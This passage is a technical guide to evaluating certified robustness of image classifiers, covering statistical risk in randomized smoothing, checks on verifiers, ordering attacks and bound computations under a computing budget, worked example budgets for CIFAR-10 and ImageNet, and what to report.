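Statistical mistakes can affect any smoothed classifier. The usual 0.1% risk of error applies to a single test, so if an evaluator retries a failed image with new noise up to 20 times, the risk can rise to 2%. Dividing the permitted risk by the number of attempts corrects this. With ten attempts, each gets a risk of 0.01%, and certifying the same radius takes a third more draws when all noisy copies get the same label. To be 99.9% confident that 10,000 certificates are all valid, the evaluator needs a risk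 of one in ten million per image, which takes 2.3 times as many draws as the usual 0.1%.

Reusing samples causes other errors. If an evaluator uses the same noisy copies to choose the most common class and to certify it, the risk doubles when two classes are tied, because either could appear to win by luck. Using the same noise for every image doesn't change the risk per image, but one unlucky sample can invalidate many certificates at once. If the developer has also tuned the network on that noise, for example by keeping the same random seed, the stated risk no longer applies.

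### Checks and their cost

None of these checks can prove that a result is correct, but most take little computing compared with a full verification.

| Check | Problem it can reveal | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run each reported counterexample on the deployed network | invalid counterexamples | one forward pass each |
| Measure accuracy with the deployed number format, hardware and batch size | backdoors like those above | one forward pass per test image and setting |
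| Attack the "proved" images with 100 PGD steps and 10 restarts | false proofs | 2,000 to 3,000 forward passes per image |
| Repeat proofs with margins close to zero in 64-bit arithmetic | rounding errors in the verifier | about twice the memory, and usually more time than the first run |
| Run the verifier on the 206 unsafe SoundnessBench points | large bugs | at most 5.7 hours, at 100 seconds per point |
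| Use a second verifier with separate code (α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT share a library) | bugs in one tool | roughly another full verification |
| Compare smoothing radii with the largest possible one, which is 3.8σ for 100,000 draws at a 0.1% risk | wrong formulas or settings | no computing |
| Ask how many attempts each smoothing certificate took and whether the noise was fresh | understated risk | no computing |
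| Certify a few images again with new noise | reused or tuned samples | usually 100,000 forward passes per image |

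## Dividing a fixed computing budget among the methods

Most images in a test set are quick to resolve, and a minority take nearly all the computing time. An evaluator should therefore run the fastest methods first and use the slow ones only on the images that remain unresolved.

### The order of the methods

1. **Classify every image once** and set aside the misclassified ones. They already count against robust accuracy, so further tests on them would be wasted.
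2. **Attack the rest.** A counterexample settles an image for good, and an attack usually takes a second or less.
3. **Compute quick bounds** for the images that survive. One round of CROWN or α-CROWN proves the easiest cases without any splitting.
4. **Run branch and bound** on what is left, with a time limit per image.
5. **Sample the undecided images.** Random draws can't prove robustness and rarely hit a counterexample that an attack missed, so sampling is worth its cost only where the other methods have failed.

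A short calculation supports this order. Suppose that method A takes a seconds per image and settles a share p of the images, while method B takes b seconds and settles a share q. Running A first takes a + (1 − p)b seconds per image on average, and running B first takes b + (1 − q)a. A should go first if

a/p < b/q,

that is, if it takes less time per settled image.

Attacks and quick bounds can score similarly on this measure. Interval bounds take only about two forward passes, so if the network was trained to keep them tight, they could be run before the attack. Every correctly classified image is still worth attacking, because a successful attack on an image "proved" robust reveals an error in the verifier.

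Existing tools follow a similar order. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) evaluates networks with interval bounds, CROWN and a PGD attack before allowing up to 600 seconds of branch and bound. The verifier in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* starts with only ten PGD steps from one random point, which take about as much computation as 20 to 30 forward passes. NNV's developers write in the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues that it searches for counterexamples with a fixed number of samples, then tries loose bounds, tighter bounds and, where possible, exact analysis.

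### How much time a cascade saves

In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of running a fast verifier based on linear bounds before a slow one based on semidefinite programming. They tested two MNIST networks, each with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, under L-infinity perturbations. The table shows the share of images each method proved robust and the average time per image.

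| Network trained with | Radius | Fast verifier | Slow verifier | Cascade | Time, slow verifier | Time, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bounds | 0.1 | 42% | 88% | 88% | 329 min | 191 min |
| Linear bounds | 0.1 | 82% | 88% | 88% | 329 min | 59 min |
| Semidefinite bounds | 0.2 | 14% | 66% | 68% | 296 min | 254 min |
| Linear bounds | 0.2 | 78% | 66% | 82% | 296 min | 65 min |
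| Semidefinite bounds | 0.25 | 14% | 22% | 36% | 156 min | 134 min |

The cascade sometimes proved more images robust than either verifier did alone, because each verifier proved some that the other missed. The slow verifier's solver often failed to converge.

The savings range from 14% to 82%, but they were probably estimated rather than measured. In every row, the cascade's time equals the slow verifier's average time multiplied by the share of images the fast verifier left undecided. The slow verifier's average is also identical for both networks. If the undecided images are harder than average, the real savings would be smaller.

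A refined cascade starts the slow verifier with only some of its constraints and adds the others if the first attempt fails. Combined with a step that skips unhelpful constraints, this raised the largest saving to 89.5%. Without that step, the refined cascade took 13.5% longer than the slow verifier alone on the first network at a radius of 0.25, probably because hard images went through every round.

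The baseline also took more than five hours per image, even for a small network. Maleki and colleagues did not compare the cascade with a branch-and-bound verifier such as α,β-CROWN, which already starts with an attack and quick bounds. Their percentages therefore don't predict how much time an evaluator would save with current tools.

*Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) reports a larger gain from attacking first. On 512 MNIST images, the average time per image fell from 1.21 to 0.22 seconds, and the attack settled 40% of the images. If the verifier took about equally long on every image, skipping that 40% would lower the average only to 0.81 seconds, including 0.08 for the attack. Something else, such as different verifier settings, must then explain most of the improvement.

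In tests by Chiu and colleagues, each proof took much more time once the branch-and-bound search began. On a CIFAR-10 network called CNN-B, with an L2 radius of 24/255, their affine-image bounds alone proved 52.5% of images robust, taking an average of 6.65 seconds per image. Adding branch and bound raised the share to 58%, close to the upper limit of 59.5%, and the average time to 10.99 seconds. The bounds thus took about 13 seconds per proved image, and the search took about 79 seconds for each additional one.

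### A worked budget for CIFAR-10-sized images

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator has 1,000 randomly chosen images with 3,072 inputs each, an L-infinity radius of 2/255 and a computer that runs 10,000 forward passes per second. The attack uses 100 steps and 10 restarts, or about 3,000 forward passes per image. For each image, quick bounds take one second, and branch and bound has a limit of 100 seconds.

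| Stage | Images tested | Total time | Result | Robust accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 1,000 | 0.1 s | 100 misclassified | 0% to 90.0% |
| Attack | 900 | about 5 min | 350 broken | 0% to 55.0% |
| Quick bounds | 550 | 9 min | 300 proved | 30.0% to 55.0% |
| Branch and bound | 250 | at most 6.9 h | 130 proved, 10 refuted, 110 undecided | 43.0% to 54.0% |
| Sampling, 100,000 draws each | 110 | 18 min | no failures | 43.0% to 54.0% |

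The attack takes 0.8 seconds per settled image, the quick bounds take 1.8 seconds, and branch and bound takes up to three minutes. Skipping the attack would also send the 350 images it breaks to the verifier, which could add 9.7 hours. Sampling all 900 correctly classified images at the start would take 2.5 hours and probably settle very few of them.

If 100,000 draws for an undecided image produce no failure, its violation probability is below 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. That confidence applies to each image separately. For 95% confidence that the bounds hold for all 110 images together, each bound may have only a 0.05/110 risk of error, which raises it to ln(110/0.05)/100,000, or about 7.7 in 100,000.

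Sampling does not change the range of 43.0% to 54.0%, because the 110 images still have neither a proof nor a counterexample. Counting them as robust would give a false verified accuracy of 54.0%. If one draw had failed, the upper limit would have fallen to 53.9%.

An evaluator with time left could try the branch-and-bound attack on the 110 undecided images. At the success rate that Zhang and colleagues reported, the attack would break about three of them and lower the upper limit by 0.3 percentage points.

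### The same procedure on ImageNet

A second hypothetical example uses 1,000 ImageNet images and an ordinary network not trained for verification. The computer runs 1,000 passes per second, roughly the speed of the ImageNet smoothing experiments by Cohen and colleagues and by Lei and colleagues. Quick bounds now take ten seconds per image, and the other settings are the same as in the first example.

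| Stage | Images tested | Total time | Result | Robust accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 1,000 | 1 s | 250 misclassified | 0% to 75.0% |
| Attack | 750 | 38 min | 400 broken | 0% to 35.0% |
| Quick bounds | 350 | 58 min | 10 proved | 1.0% to 35.0% |
| Branch and bound | 340 | at most 9.4 h | 15 proved, 5 refuted, 320 undecided | 2.5% to 34.5% |
| Sampling, 100,000 draws each | 320 | 8.9 h | no failures | 2.5% to 34.5% |

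Branch and bound narrows the range by only two percentage points in about nine hours, compared with 14 points in seven hours in the first example. A trial on 20 random images would have taken at most 33 minutes. If the verifier settled none of them, the evaluator could be 95% confident that it would settle fewer than 14% of such images.

A stronger attack would be a better use of the time. Another 10,000 passes on each of the 350 surviving images would take 58 minutes and might lower the upper limit further. The evaluator could also reduce the sample to 10,000 draws per image, which would take less than an hour and bound each violation probability at 3 in 10,000.

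### When to stop proving

The evaluation can stop as soon as the range is narrow enough to show whether the network meets the required robust accuracy. If the first network must reach at least 60%, the five-minute attack is enough to show that it fails. If 40% is enough, the evaluator can stop once the verifier has proved 400 images robust. If the requirement is 50%, even seven hours would not be enough to decide.

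With 1,000 random images, the estimated share with any given property is uncertain by about three percentage points either way. Once the share of undecided images is well below that, testing more images improves an estimate for the whole population more than settling the last few cases does.

Most of the verification time usually goes to images that the verifier never settles. *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* (Kaulen, König and Hoos, 2025) trains a classifier to predict which runs will time out. The predictions are updated every ten seconds, based on measures of progress such as the current bounds, the number of subproblems and the share already proved. The method stops a run if the classifier's confidence in a timeout is at least 99%. The table shows results for α,β-CROWN with a 600-second limit. The time lost to timeouts is the number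 of unsolved images multiplied by that limit.

| Benchmark | Images | Solved | Total time | Lost to timeouts | Time with early stopping | Solved with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet 2B | 703 | 619 | 15.2 h | 14.0 h | 4.3 h | 619 |
| CIFAR-10, Marabou | 500 | 193 | 51.7 h | 51.2 h | 2.5 h | 192 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 361 | 24.7 h | 23.2 h | 4.9 h | 360 |
| TinyImageNet | 500 | 421 | 14.6 h | 13.2 h | 4.5 h | 421 |

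In simulations on completed runs, early stopping saved an average of 64% of the time across all benchmarks and three verifiers. Each prediction came from a classifier trained on four fifths of the images in the same benchmark, so a new user would first have to run many similar images to the full time limit. The method therefore mainly helps people who verify the same kind of network repeatedly.

A shorter time limit is simpler. The 619 solved images on ResNet 2B took about 1.2 hours in total, so fewer than 70 of them took more than a minute. With a 60-second limit, the whole run would take at most 2.6 hours. An evaluator can also start with 10 seconds per image, then give the unsolved ones 100 seconds. Even if the verifier restarts from scratch, the first attempt adds at most a tenth to the time for the hardest images.

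Proofs are very unlikely to succeed on some networks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports results for adversarially trained networks under L-infinity perturbations. Its AutoAttack upper bounds on robust accuracy cover the full test sets, while proofs were attempted on only the first 500 images.

| Dataset and radius | Upper limit from AutoAttack | Proved robust |
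|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 34.2% | 17.4% |
| ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 25.3% | 0.0% |

If about 42% of the 500 CIFAR-10 images survive the attack at 8/255, running the verifier for the full 600 seconds on each survivor takes 35 hours and proves none of them robust. The verifier does much better on TinyImageNet, so a short trial is more reliable than a general rule about adversarially trained networks. If the trial fails, the evaluator should report the attack's upper bound on robust accuracy and the sampling results, and state that there is no useful lower bound.

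That may not be enough for an owner who needs a guarantee. For L-infinity perturbations, the best option is usually to retrain the network so that proofs become easier, although this lowers accuracy somewhat. For L2 perturbations, the owner can switch to a smoothed classifier if they can accept about 100 forward passes per prediction and a small risk of a wrong certificate.

Certifying 1,000 ImageNet images with 10,000 draws each takes 2.8 hours at 1,000 passes per second, less than a third of the time limit for branch and bound in the example. It would take about 64 hours with a large diffusion denoiser at the speed Lei and colleagues measured. The evaluator also has to measure the smoothed classifier's accuracy.

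### What to report

The table lists what a reader needs in order to interpret a result, with entries for the CIFAR-10-sized example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Perturbation set | L-infinity radius 2/255, pixel values kept between 0 and 1 |
| Test images | 1,000, chosen at random |
| Attack budget | PGD on the margin, 100 steps, 10 restarts |
| Verifier budget | tool and version, number format, hardware, 100 seconds per image |
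| Misclassified, broken or refuted | 100 + 350 + 10 |
| Proved robust | 300 + 130 |
| Undecided | 110, all timeouts (list crashes and memory failures separately) |
| Robust accuracy | between 43.0% and 54.0% |
| Noise distribution | uniform over the perturbation set, independent for each pixel value |
| Sampling budget | 100,000 draws for each of the 110 undecided images, no failures |
| Confidence level | 95%: below 3 in 100,000 for each image, or 7.7 in 100,000 for all 110 together |

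For a smoothed classifier, the report should also give the noise level σ, the number of noise samples per input, the error probability per certificate and the share of inputs on which the classifier abstains.

The choice of images can change the result considerably. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports a proved accuracy for one network of 13.96% on the full set of reduced ImageNet images but 5.6% on the first 500. A random sample of that size would almost never be so far off, so the first 500 were probably unrepresentative, perhaps because the files were sorted by class.

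Undecided images need to stay in the total. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) limits each query to 45 seconds and reports the share of timeouts for each dataset, but leaves timed-out queries out of its robustness statistics. This makes little difference there because only 1% to 5% of queries in the main results timed out. In the CIFAR-10-sized example, leaving out the undecided images would give a single figure of 48.3% (430/890), although the true figure could be anywhere from 43.0% to 54.0%.

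Average running times also need an explanation of how timeouts are counted. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) states that its averages count each timeout as the full 120 seconds. Reporting the number of timeouts and the median time for solved images makes it easier to judge whether a longer limit would help.
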